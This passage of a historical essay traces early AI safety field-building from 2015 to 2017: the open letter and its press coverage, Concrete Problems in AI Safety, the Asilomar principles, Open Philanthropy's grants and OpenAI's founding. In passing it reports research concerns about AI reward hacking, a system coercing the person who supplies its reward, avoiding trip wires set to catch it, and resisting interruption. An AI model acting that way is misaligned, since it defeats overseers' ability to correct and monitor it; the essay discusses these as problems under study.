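Russell and colleagues also argued that very capable AI did not have to be likely to justify modest research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. The comparison supports spending something before the odds are clear, but it is a weaker guide to how much. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and a policy reliably pays out, whereas nobody knew how much the research would reduce the danger. They "vigorously" rejected the label "anti-AI", which people had evidently already applied to their agenda.

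### What the BBC and CNET reported

The documents were mildly worded, but the BBC headlined its article *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. The signatories had made no such pledge. They had asked for more research, not for limits on it. Most of the article summarised the documents fairly, including the concern about jobs, but it began with Hawking and Musk and repeated Hawking's warning about the end of the human race under the subheading "Rampant AI".

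Statt's (2015) CNET article, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, went further. He opened by writing that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was decades away, but that experts were preparing for when, "not if", machines become smarter than people. He also wrote that the signatories had pledged to coordinate progress "safely and carefully" so that AI would not grow beyond human control, but the letter contains no such pledge. Three days later, TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* (2015) used the same phrase about careful coordination.

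Other outlets covered the letter more calmly. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) quoted its line about benefits and pitfalls, and listed loss of control alongside autonomous weapons and liability for driverless cars. The article shows that journalists could report the letter accurately within a day or so.

Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to more immediate problems. He was concerned about systems that reach a broadly stated goal in a way nobody anticipated, such as mortgage software that looks too deeply into an applicant's data. He said one could worry about superintelligence, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people should try to define the problem, as physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic catastrophe.

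Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. She said the organisers had wanted to present AI researchers as "a community of responsible people" trying to build beneficial machines.

Popular Science accused the BBC and CNET of misleading their readers. Within days, Musk announced $10 million for research grants that the institute would administer, and said, "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur." The magazine later added a note to its account admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

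The BBC and CNET had misreported the letter, but they had not invented the concern behind it. An organisation devoted to existential risk had written it after a conference with a session on the intelligence explosion, and its most famous signatories had recently spoken of human extinction. The letter gave reporters little to quote, and the organisers had kept them away from the discussions. Hawking's earlier remarks were easy to find and much more vivid, and the organisers had little control over whether journalists quoted them alongside the letter.

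### Five problems and a cleaning robot

An open letter could be vague, but researchers needed specific problems to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) described five. Six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote the paper. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended the Puerto Rico conference.

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended harm from a badly designed AI system. The definition covers anything from a broken vase to a catastrophe, but it excludes the deliberate use of AI to do damage, which they mentioned separately. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

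| Problem | Where the fault lies | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores most of the surroundings | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Close its eyes, if it earns reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot afford to check the true objective often | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
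| Safe exploration | The robot learns by trying things | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The new setting differs from the training | Use office methods that are dangerous in a factory |

The paper explains why these seemingly small problems are hard. A designer could try to prevent side effects by giving the robot a penalty that grows as the room moves further from its starting state. But the robot would then try to stop every other change as well, including those that people make.

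A better method compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had remained passive. That fails when stopping is dangerous, for example while the robot is carrying a heavy box. Another possibility is to limit how much influence the robot could have. One standard measure of influence counts the distinct outcomes an agent can bring about. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of influence, because it can only press the button or not.

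Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that an ordinary laboratory could run and a doctoral student could start without reading Bostrom. To study side effects, researchers could have a simulated agent move a block through a room full of vases without telling it to avoid them. To study oversight, they could train a program to play Atari games while rarely giving it the real score, so that it had to learn from the on-screen display. To study distributional shift, they could build a speech recogniser that detects when an unfamiliar accent has made it unreliable.

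In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives, but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They thought invoking them could lead to needless speculation and imprecision. In their review of related work, they listed Bostrom's institute and MIRI under "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. In their conclusion, they called small accidents "a very concrete threat" and larger ones "more difficult to gauge".

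"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still includes frightening possibilities, though a casual reader could miss them. The sixth cause it lists for reward hacking is that a machine's reward must come from some physical process, which the machine could tamper with. If a person supplies the reward, the machine has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Amodei and colleagues also suggested leaving deliberate loopholes as "trip wires" to catch a misbehaving system, but noted that a sufficiently capable one might recognise the trap and avoid it.

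Later publications continued to describe the field as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called that paper a landmark and used its list of problems to introduce a field it defined by the long-term risks of AGI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the 2016 paper's example of a cleaning robot, but noted that later researchers had widened "safety" to include monitoring and effects on society.

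### "Shovel ready" topics for the White House

Bostrom adopted the same style when he addressed the American government. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) invited the public to comment in no more than 2,000 words by 22 July. The White House (2016) received 161 responses. As MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* shows, Bostrom's submission for the Future of Humanity Institute recommended four "shovel ready" research topics, a phrase usually applied to building projects that can start at once:

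- **Scalable oversight** means keeping a system's behaviour as intended when feedback becomes rare.
- **Interruptibility** means removing a system's incentive to resist human interference.
- **Reward hacking** means finding destructive shortcuts to a literal objective, which the research would prevent.
- **Value learning** means inferring what people want from their behaviour, even when they are not perfectly rational.

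*Concrete Problems* also listed oversight and reward hacking. For each topic, Bostrom gave a question, a recent paper and the practical benefit of an answer. He said research on interruptibility would let people halt "even high capability AI systems" in an emergency. He also said the topics would help with "long term concerns", a very mild phrase for the dangers in *Superintelligence*.

*Artificial intelligence* (Thornhill, 2016), a Financial Times interview with Bostrom published that month, was more dramatic. It opened with mass extinctions, which was the journalist's choice, and presented AI as, in Bostrom's view, the world's greatest opportunity and its greatest threat. The interview is consistent with the submission, since someone who thinks AI could be the greatest threat has good reason to recommend research on switching it off. Officials who read only the submission would have learned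 what to fund but little about how much Bostrom thought was at stake.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar, and sought agreement on more than research. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that the organisers distilled existing reports into a list of principles and surveyed the guests before they arrived. Small groups then revised the wording, sometimes producing several versions of one principle. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants in a last survey.

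The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) were more explicit about long-term risks than the 2015 letter. The last five principles, under "Longer-term Issues", mention superintelligence, machines that improve themselves and "catastrophic or existential risks". The organisers met a 90 per cent approval threshold by hedging the wording. Principle 19 advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. Principle 20 says only that advanced AI "could" bring a profound change in the history of life.

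Principle 21 calls for efforts against AI risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact normally means probability multiplied by severity. Someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is practically zero can therefore accept the principle and do practically nothing, while Bostrom can conclude from it that the risk deserves an enormous effort, because he thinks the possible loss is so large. People disagreed mostly about these estimates, and the principle only covers how to act on them.

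Signatories read even the cautious Principle 19 in different ways. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist but was bothered that it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was far more worried about job losses and terrorists programming AI to kill. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, took it as a reason to assume that AI would become "maximally capable" and to prepare for the worst. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) read Principles 19 and 20 as describing AI's "unlimited potential".

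### Agreement without the larger concern

The approach made the subject more respectable. In 2009 AI's professional society had proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. In 2015 its president signed the same letter as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Later that year Bostrom spoke at the Royal Society, one of the world's oldest scientific institutions, and Khatchadourian wrote that the gulf between transhumanists and scientists was slowly shrinking.

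Signatures are weaker evidence that scientists had come to share Bostrom's concern. A signature is evidence of a belief only if people who hold that belief are more likely to sign than people who don't. Bostrom and Etzioni had equally good reasons to sign the letter as it was worded. The long list of signatories therefore shows wide support for research on reliable AI, but it is very little evidence of how many of them feared losing control of AI.

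AAAI's 2016 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is an example of this kind of agreement, because it fully accepted the engineering problems but saw nothing unusual to worry about beyond them. AAAI called research on safer methods urgent and proposed a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It also said that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, and that most AI researchers doubted Bostrom's account of superintelligence.

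People at two think tanks used the safety researchers' own words in submissions opposing stronger measures. William Rinehart of the American Action Forum summarised the three sources of accidents in *Concrete Problems*. He argued that accidents would vary too much between industries for a single set of rules, and that prescriptive federal regulation was "hardly justifiable at this time". The Niskanen Center told officials that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction, and quoted the Future of Life Institute's advice to support safety research without impeding technology. Neither submission misused the material, because a list of research problems contains no argument for regulation.

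Mild wording can also arouse suspicion. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) criticised the Asilomar principles as vague and as the product of a meeting closed to the public. They saw the process partly as a way to promote longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a moral priority now. They point out that when the institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, it cited the "widely-endorsed" principles and quoted the one about profound change. The institute was using a cautious sentence that people had accepted in 2017 to support a demand that the principles do not contain. This lends some support to Weld's worry about what the wording implied, though the institute had published the principles in full and anyone could decline to sign.

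Some people who took superintelligence seriously objected to treating safety as ordinary machine-learning research. Andrew Critch of MIRI told the White House that machine-learning researchers often find it faster to build something and see what happens than to work out the result in advance. He thought this was useful for present systems but reckless for superintelligent ones, and wanted researchers to adopt the habits of computer security, where people look for ways a system could fail before relying on it. Amodei and colleagues had conceded part of the point, writing that designers could often correct reward hacking in simple systems through repeated testing without much harm, but that the problem might become more severe as agents grew more capable. Researchers who learned about safety from examples like the cleaning robot would be used to trying again after a failure.

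## The case for quiet field-building, and what funders were told

By the start of 2015, AI safety research had been described in respectable terms but had hardly any money. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review of the field, puts the annual budget of Nick Bostrom's institute at about $1 million and MIRI's 2014 income at $1.24 million. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a grantmaker that had grown out of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

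From 2016 Open Philanthropy was the main institutional funder of AI safety work, and its staff preferred field-building to public warnings. They wanted to fund researchers, workshops and research agendas until a new research area existed, and to discuss the risk mainly with people who could work on it. For this they needed some donors and a few dozen good scientists, and they thought alarming everyone else might drive the scientists away.

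### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

The first large donation was well publicized. On 15 January 2015, four days after the Future of Life Institute released its open letter, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted. Some signatories did not share his fear of superintelligence, but he took their signatures as support for it, so the letter's mild wording helped to raise the money.

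Elon Musk's $10 million gift drew dramatic headlines, including The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) and Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015).

The Future of Life Institute was franker with applicants than it had been with signatories. Its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), said that creating human-level or superhuman AI would be the biggest event in history and "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and their co-authors had used almost the same sentence in The Independent. The institute gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it far surpassed existing systems. But it also accepted work on present problems that might be a first step, so researchers could apply without expecting superintelligence.

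Someone who posted the call for proposals on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, gave yet another explanation for the gift. According to *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants* (2015), Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and AI's links to existential risk had motivated it.

Expert reviewers judged the proposals confidentially in two rounds, as American science agencies do. One criterion was the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding, so a project that was unlikely to succeed could still win funding if success would be important enough. The institute wanted projects that were scientifically rigorous but too speculative or long-term for the usual funders. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

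The Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) reported that about 300 teams had applied for a total of about $100 million. In July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) listed projects on learning human preferences from behaviour, making AI systems explain their decisions and keeping weapons under human control. MIRI won a grant to study superintelligent systems, and Oxford and Cambridge won one for a joint policy centre. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, received money to study how a system can behave cautiously when it encounters something its designers didn't anticipate.

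Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of the total. Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million, and the institute had to spend it in equal parts over three years, which made one-year and two-year projects awkward to fund. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the staff added money partly because they did not want good academics to apply, be turned down and lose interest in the subject. Dario Amodei, one of the staff's technical advisers, joined the review panel.

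After eighteen months, Open Philanthropy reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. When it decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects were going to miss out on funding, and six of those eight had gone fairly well. Russell had also added similar language to a call for proposals from the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research.

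However, the staff had become more worried that some applicants had described their existing research as safety research without changing it. Many three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than the staff thought a single graduate student would cost. Deep learning was somewhat under-represented, perhaps because some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. This was a serious gap because progress in deep learning was the main reason researchers had begun to take the subject more seriously.

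### Karnofsky's argument for making AI a priority

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and ran Open Philanthropy, publicly criticised MIRI's case in 2012. In May 2016 he announced that his senior staff would spend more time that year on potential risks from advanced AI than on any other cause. He argued that the technology might come soon, the stakes were very high, few people were working on the problem, useful work was possible, and publicity could do harm.

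In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) started with a new term, "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that greatly accelerated science, for example, could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities. The term let him discuss the future of AI with researchers without first defending the idea of superintelligence.

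He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He was only fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, but highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least 10 per cent by 2036.

Karnofsky based his 10 per cent estimate less on surveys than on long discussions with three young researchers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who would publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three colleagues the following month. The three researchers and three other people had tried to list the kinds of reasoning that people can do and machines could not. The list did not seem especially long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. The survey Karnofsky thought most useful, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, implied at least a 10 per cent chance that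 machines would be able to do most human jobs within 20 years, but he suspected that respondents had answered without much thought.

This was an attempt to avoid what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action because a payoff would be enormous, however unlikely it is. Karnofsky had accused advocates of AI safety of similar reasoning. He answered that his own investigation could have come out the other way. He would have given a lower figure if the list had been much longer, or if his advisers had thought transformative AI less likely. For comparison, he gave at most a 5 per cent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

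A second post by Karnofsky, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the remaining premises. He thought transformative AI would probably be good for the world, but that terrorists or authoritarian governments could misuse it, and that a very capable system with a badly specified goal could cause a global catastrophe by accident. He doubted such an accident was likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but thought the stakes made even a modest chance important.

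Karnofsky also thought that few people were working on these risks. Musk had turned to a new company, OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale. Few researchers with mainstream machine learning experience worked at the organisations concerned with AI risk.

His biggest reservation had been whether anyone could do useful work so early. He had once assumed that transformative AI would differ so much from existing systems that present research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because that objection is weaker if the technology arrives within 20 years, which was the possibility he most wanted to prepare for. He had also learned of specific technical problems, such as stopping a system from tampering with its own reward. And if the early research proved useless, the people who had done it would still be available to work on later problems.

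Karnofsky wanted to do all this quietly because he believed that attempts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media stories. Such stories might lead governments to regulate too early, which could slow useful systems that posed little danger or drive research abroad. Researchers who opposed regulation, the people he most needed, might then become hostile to any discussion of risk.

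### Conversations and principles

Before publishing, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle to discuss its plans, and tried especially hard to reach critics. By May it had spoken to 25, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior industry researchers. Karnofsky reported finding fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the 25 had not thought much about the risks, but seemed generally supportive.

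The missing conversations matter because Karnofsky acknowledged that a few prominent researchers he thought might be highly sceptical had declined to talk. He described only "a couple" of the 25 people he reached as highly sceptical. If that means two, they were 8 per cent. If all ten people he didn't reach were also highly sceptical, the true figure would be 12 out of 35, or about a third. Those he reached may also have been less blunt because they were talking to a potential funder.

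Karnofsky then stated several principles for the work:

- Keep the benefits of AI in view, and communicate accordingly.
- Involve people with strong technical expertise in decisions.
- Seek a lot of advice before making major grants.
- Prefer work that would be useful in many possible futures to work that depends on a precise prediction.
- Distinguish the highest-stakes risks from lesser ones.

He hoped to interest people in reducing the risks "without causing people to view AI as more threatening than positive". This did not require secrecy, and Open Philanthropy published its forecast, its doubts and long explanations of its larger grants. But a blog post of many thousands of words, with separate confidence levels for its 10 per cent and 1 per cent estimates, reaches a different audience from a remark about summoning demons.

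### What a funder can do with a 10 per cent chance

Karnofsky said he was using an "expected-value framework", multiplying probability by stakes. He did not publish a full calculation, but an example shows how 10 per cent could be enough to justify a grant. Only the first of these numbers is his, and the rest are invented:

- Chance of transformative AI within 20 years: 10 per cent
- Chance that it then causes a global catastrophe: 5 per cent
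- Deaths in the catastrophe: 1 billion
- Share of the risk that a research programme removes: 1 per cent
- Cost of the programme: $50 million

The chance of catastrophe within 20 years is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The programme removes a hundredth of that, lowering the chance by 1 in 20,000. Multiplied by a billion deaths, this comes to 50,000 lives saved on average, at $1,000 each. The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

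| Share of the risk removed | Cost per life with a 10% forecast | Cost per life with a 1% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | $100,000 | $1 million |

Karnofsky had spent much of a year on the forecast, but cutting it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent only multiplies the cost of the same expected benefit by ten. Estimates of the research's effect could be wrong by a far larger factor, and nobody had any data on it. A donor could therefore have accepted everything in his first post and still reasonably decided not to give.

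The same numbers would be a poor basis for a public warning. On these assumptions, there is a 199 in 200 chance of no such catastrophe within 20 years, so a public figure who announced the danger would probably seem to have been wrong, and people might take the next warning less seriously. A funder such as Open Philanthropy could accept those odds because it practised what it called "hits-based giving" and expected a few successes to make up for many failures.

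But low odds alone do not rule out a public campaign. If a campaign reduced the risk as much as the research did and cost no more, it would pass the same test. Karnofsky's argument against a campaign therefore also depended on his claim that publicity could make matters worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign has a 60 per cent chance of removing 1 per cent of the risk and a 40 per cent chance of adding 2 per cent by turning researchers against the subject. On average it would increase the risk by 0.2 per cent, so it would be a bad idea even if it were free.

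The case for quiet field-building depends heavily on how likely and how bad a backlash would be. Karnofsky did not name any regulation that press coverage had provoked or any researcher it had made hostile. Fear of a backlash was still reasonable, since Russell had told GiveWell that some of his colleagues took talk of risk as an attack on their field.

### Friends as advisers

Karnofsky himself raised the objection that he might be in an "echo chamber". He described Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt as close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers. The 2015 grants involved similar personal ties. GiveWell disclosed that MIRI's director, who had applied for money, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and that a third analyst had previously run MIRI.

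He replied that he had no better source, because few experts would spend months on speculative discussions that did nothing for their careers. Those who would were his friends, and he saw no sense in discarding what he had learned from them for that reason. In addition, Open Philanthropy had taken part in the 2015 grants only because an expert panel chose the winners.

The first part of that reply explains why the friends were useful, but it does not make their estimates independent of one another or of his. Outsiders could not check those estimates either. Karnofsky acknowledged that his view rested on many undocumented conversations, and his advisers had not yet decided whether to publish their list of open problems. Scientists normally guard against echo chambers by publishing their reasoning for strangers to criticize, which is harder when the important discussions are private.

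Open Philanthropy's 2015 review illustrates the danger, because its staff reached the same conclusion from two opposite readings of the evidence. They were unsure whether those who signed the open letter had meant to support research on loss of control. If the signers had, the staff saw that as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If not, the staff thought they had signed without engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern. A careful rebuttal by experts could have weakened the case for concern, and the staff had looked for one, but they found the published attempts largely unconvincing.

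### Leaving the public debate to others

Funders do not reduce publicity by avoiding it. Musk's gift made the news because he was famous, and the institute's carefully worded documents did not prevent the jokes about murderous robots. When the people with the most detailed view of a risk discuss it only in blog posts and private meetings, the public hears about it from celebrities and from researchers who dismiss it.

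Karnofsky partly accepted this. He wrote in 2016 that AI risk had received so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that premature regulation was "already a live risk". He therefore wanted to support institutions that could provide credible public analysis of whether governments should intervene. He was wary of paying people to discuss misuse, because they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible.

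He was willing to fund such analysis even if it amounted to "simply making the case against such things for the foreseeable future". Open Philanthropy had likewise said in its 2015 review that it was premature to advocate regulation, and guessed that more thoughtful work on policy would make unwarranted rules less likely. The funder was open about this substantial political judgement, but a small group had reached it largely in conversation with AI researchers, whose work the rules would restrict. People outside that group might have given more weight to the danger of acting too late.

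### How fear of AI helped to pay for building it

The most damaging charge is that people who worried about AI ended up paying to develop it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, in which Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Leo Szilard had helped to start the original Manhattan Project for much the same reason, fearing that a dangerous rival might otherwise build an atomic bomb first.

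Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges. They planned to share its technology widely, so that no single company would control a machine far more powerful than anyone else's. Altman argued that if many people had AIs, those AIs could restrain the occasional bad actor.

Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog post from the same month, objects that this solves the wrong problem, because it hardly matters whether a superintelligent machine's owner is good or evil if nobody yet knows how to control it. The post imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests his system until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing and finishes sooner. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can use them at once, so the most careless person sets the pace. The blogger knew that some of OpenAI's backers had read Bostrom and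 were deeply concerned about AI risk, and thought the project looked like "an act of desperation" in a competition that was already intensifying.

The objection is strong if AI goes from modest to superhuman very quickly. It is much weaker if there are years between generations of systems, because people could then find and correct many of Dr. Amoral's mistakes. In that case, the concentration of power that worried Altman would be a more pressing problem.

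In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) records $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, an eighth of the OpenAI grant.

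Open Philanthropy (2017) explained in detail why it funded OpenAI. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on sharing AI broadly, because institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure, but it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It thought that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on risk. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

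Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI the benefit of its reputation in exchange for a board seat. The $30 million grant was only 3 per cent of OpenAI's billion dollars, so he inferred that OpenAI wanted approval from the best-known funder of AI safety rather than the money. He argued that later donors would take the grant as evidence that OpenAI was good for safety. One commenter replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another pointed out that the billion dollars had been pledged and might not all have been received.

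The second commenter had a good point. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that OpenAI later put Musk's donations to the non-profit at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million. $30 million is more than a fifth of that total of roughly $135 million. This undermines Hoffman's argument that the sum was trivial to OpenAI, but it strengthens another he made in the comments, because if the money was substantial, a safety funder had paid for a substantial part of an organisation that Hoffman believed was increasing the risk.

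A participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a later discussion among effective altruists, rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. The participant recalled that Altman had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined, and that Karnofsky had pressed the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Both points are plausible, but the grant could have helped OpenAI grow faster even if OpenAI would have existed without it, and the effect of one director's persuasion is very hard to measure.

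The emails are good evidence that worry about AI was one reason for founding OpenAI, but much of that worry concerned a particular competitor. Musk wrote in 2016 that Google-owned DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. It is harder to say how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. Google, Facebook and Baidu were already spending heavily on deep learning for commercial reasons, and would have continued without Bostrom's book. Still, by 2026 Musk was telling a court that his early donations had helped create an $800 billion company, according to Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026). An organisation of that size must have added to the competition.

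Warnings about superintelligence can have this effect because they describe it as both dangerous and powerful. Someone who hears that the first superintelligent machine could overpower humanity may decide that nobody should build one yet, or that the right people should build it first. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined what happens when companies and governments talk about the need to build it first. By then, China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and companies were competing for a small pool of researchers.

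Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, distinguished the dangers of a real AI race from the dangers of talking about one. People who believe they are in a race have a reason to neglect safety and governance, and the same belief may bring governments closer to conflict. If their rivals notice and speed up too, the belief can help create a real race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

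Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had wanted something similar. In an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, he hoped to make the discussion about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". By 2017 the founders were arguing over which of them should run OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts that two of them warned Musk his plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

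## The case for reassuring the public

Holden Karnofsky worried that publicity about AI risk would turn researchers against the subject. Several prominent researchers were already annoyed because they thought the alarm was doing more harm than AI itself was likely to do. The systems they built were narrow, meaning each did one kind of task, and nobody knew how to get from these to general AI. Fear might also lead governments to cut research budgets or hold back useful products. These researchers wanted people who worked on AI to tell the public that a machine takeover was nowhere near.

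### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known comparison. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he said he did not try to prevent AI from turning evil for the same reason that "I don't work on combating ..." Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about that now.

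Ng's evidence came from machine translation. The best systems had been trained on nearly all the text available in both English and Chinese, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". The first inference is sound, but the second needs another premise, because a machine that learns inefficiently might still match people with enough data and computing power.

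The Mars comparison combines two claims, that evil AI is far off and that working on the problem now is futile, and one could be true without the other. Ng was vague about the timing, saying that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and adding, "I don't know". He was firmer about the futility, and in early 2015 he had a point, since researchers had few well-defined problems to work on. Sixteen months later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described experiments that a doctoral student could start right away.

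*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply to Ng's Mars comparison. According to the reply, nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and universities are spending heavily to make AI more capable. A better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks nobody needs to worry about the danger yet. It is less effective against Ng's main point, that all this spending was not leading towards human-level AI.

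Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, but said of the risk, "I don't object to people starting committees to study this" (Fortune, 2016). He added that he didn't want to join one, although he had already served on the AAAI panel of 2008–09.

### A science test for 13-year-olds

Oren Etzioni ran an institute that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen had set up in 2014, partly to counter the idea that AI threatened humanity. In *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a late-2016 interview in Scientific American, Etzioni described an attempt to measure how far AI had to go: a $50,000 prize for software that could pass an American eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for several months, and none scored above 60 per cent, even though they had to answer only the multiple-choice questions.

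The best programs answered largely by statistical guesswork. One question was whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducted electricity best. A program could choose the bat because "iron" and "electricity" appear together in documents more often than "plastic" and "electricity", without knowing anything about conduction. Etzioni called existing systems "narrow savants". AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, had trained on 30 million positions but could not read a paragraph.

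The test was good for checking excited claims about what AI could already do, but it couldn't be used to predict how quickly the scores would rise, which people needed to know to decide when to start safety research.

Etzioni conceded more about long-term risk than his headlines suggested. He told Scientific American that over a thousand years it was "absolutely" possible that AI could doom the human race. In *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016), he accepted that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He complained that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates always included a qualifier such as "eventually" or "could", and that the public never heard it. He wanted people to talk about jobs, weapons and discrimination in lending instead. He also proposed "AI guardians", programs that would check whether other AI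 systems were obeying the law, an idea similar to what safety researchers were calling scalable oversight.

Etzioni also disliked the alarm for a humanitarian reason. He hoped AI would help doctors avoid mistakes, which he thought were the third-leading cause of death in American hospitals. If he was right, a scare that delayed such systems by even a year would lead to many deaths. People who warned about superintelligence tended to put the cost of precaution at a few million dollars of research, which was accurate only as long as nobody demanded restrictions.

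### The professional societies and the fear of a backlash

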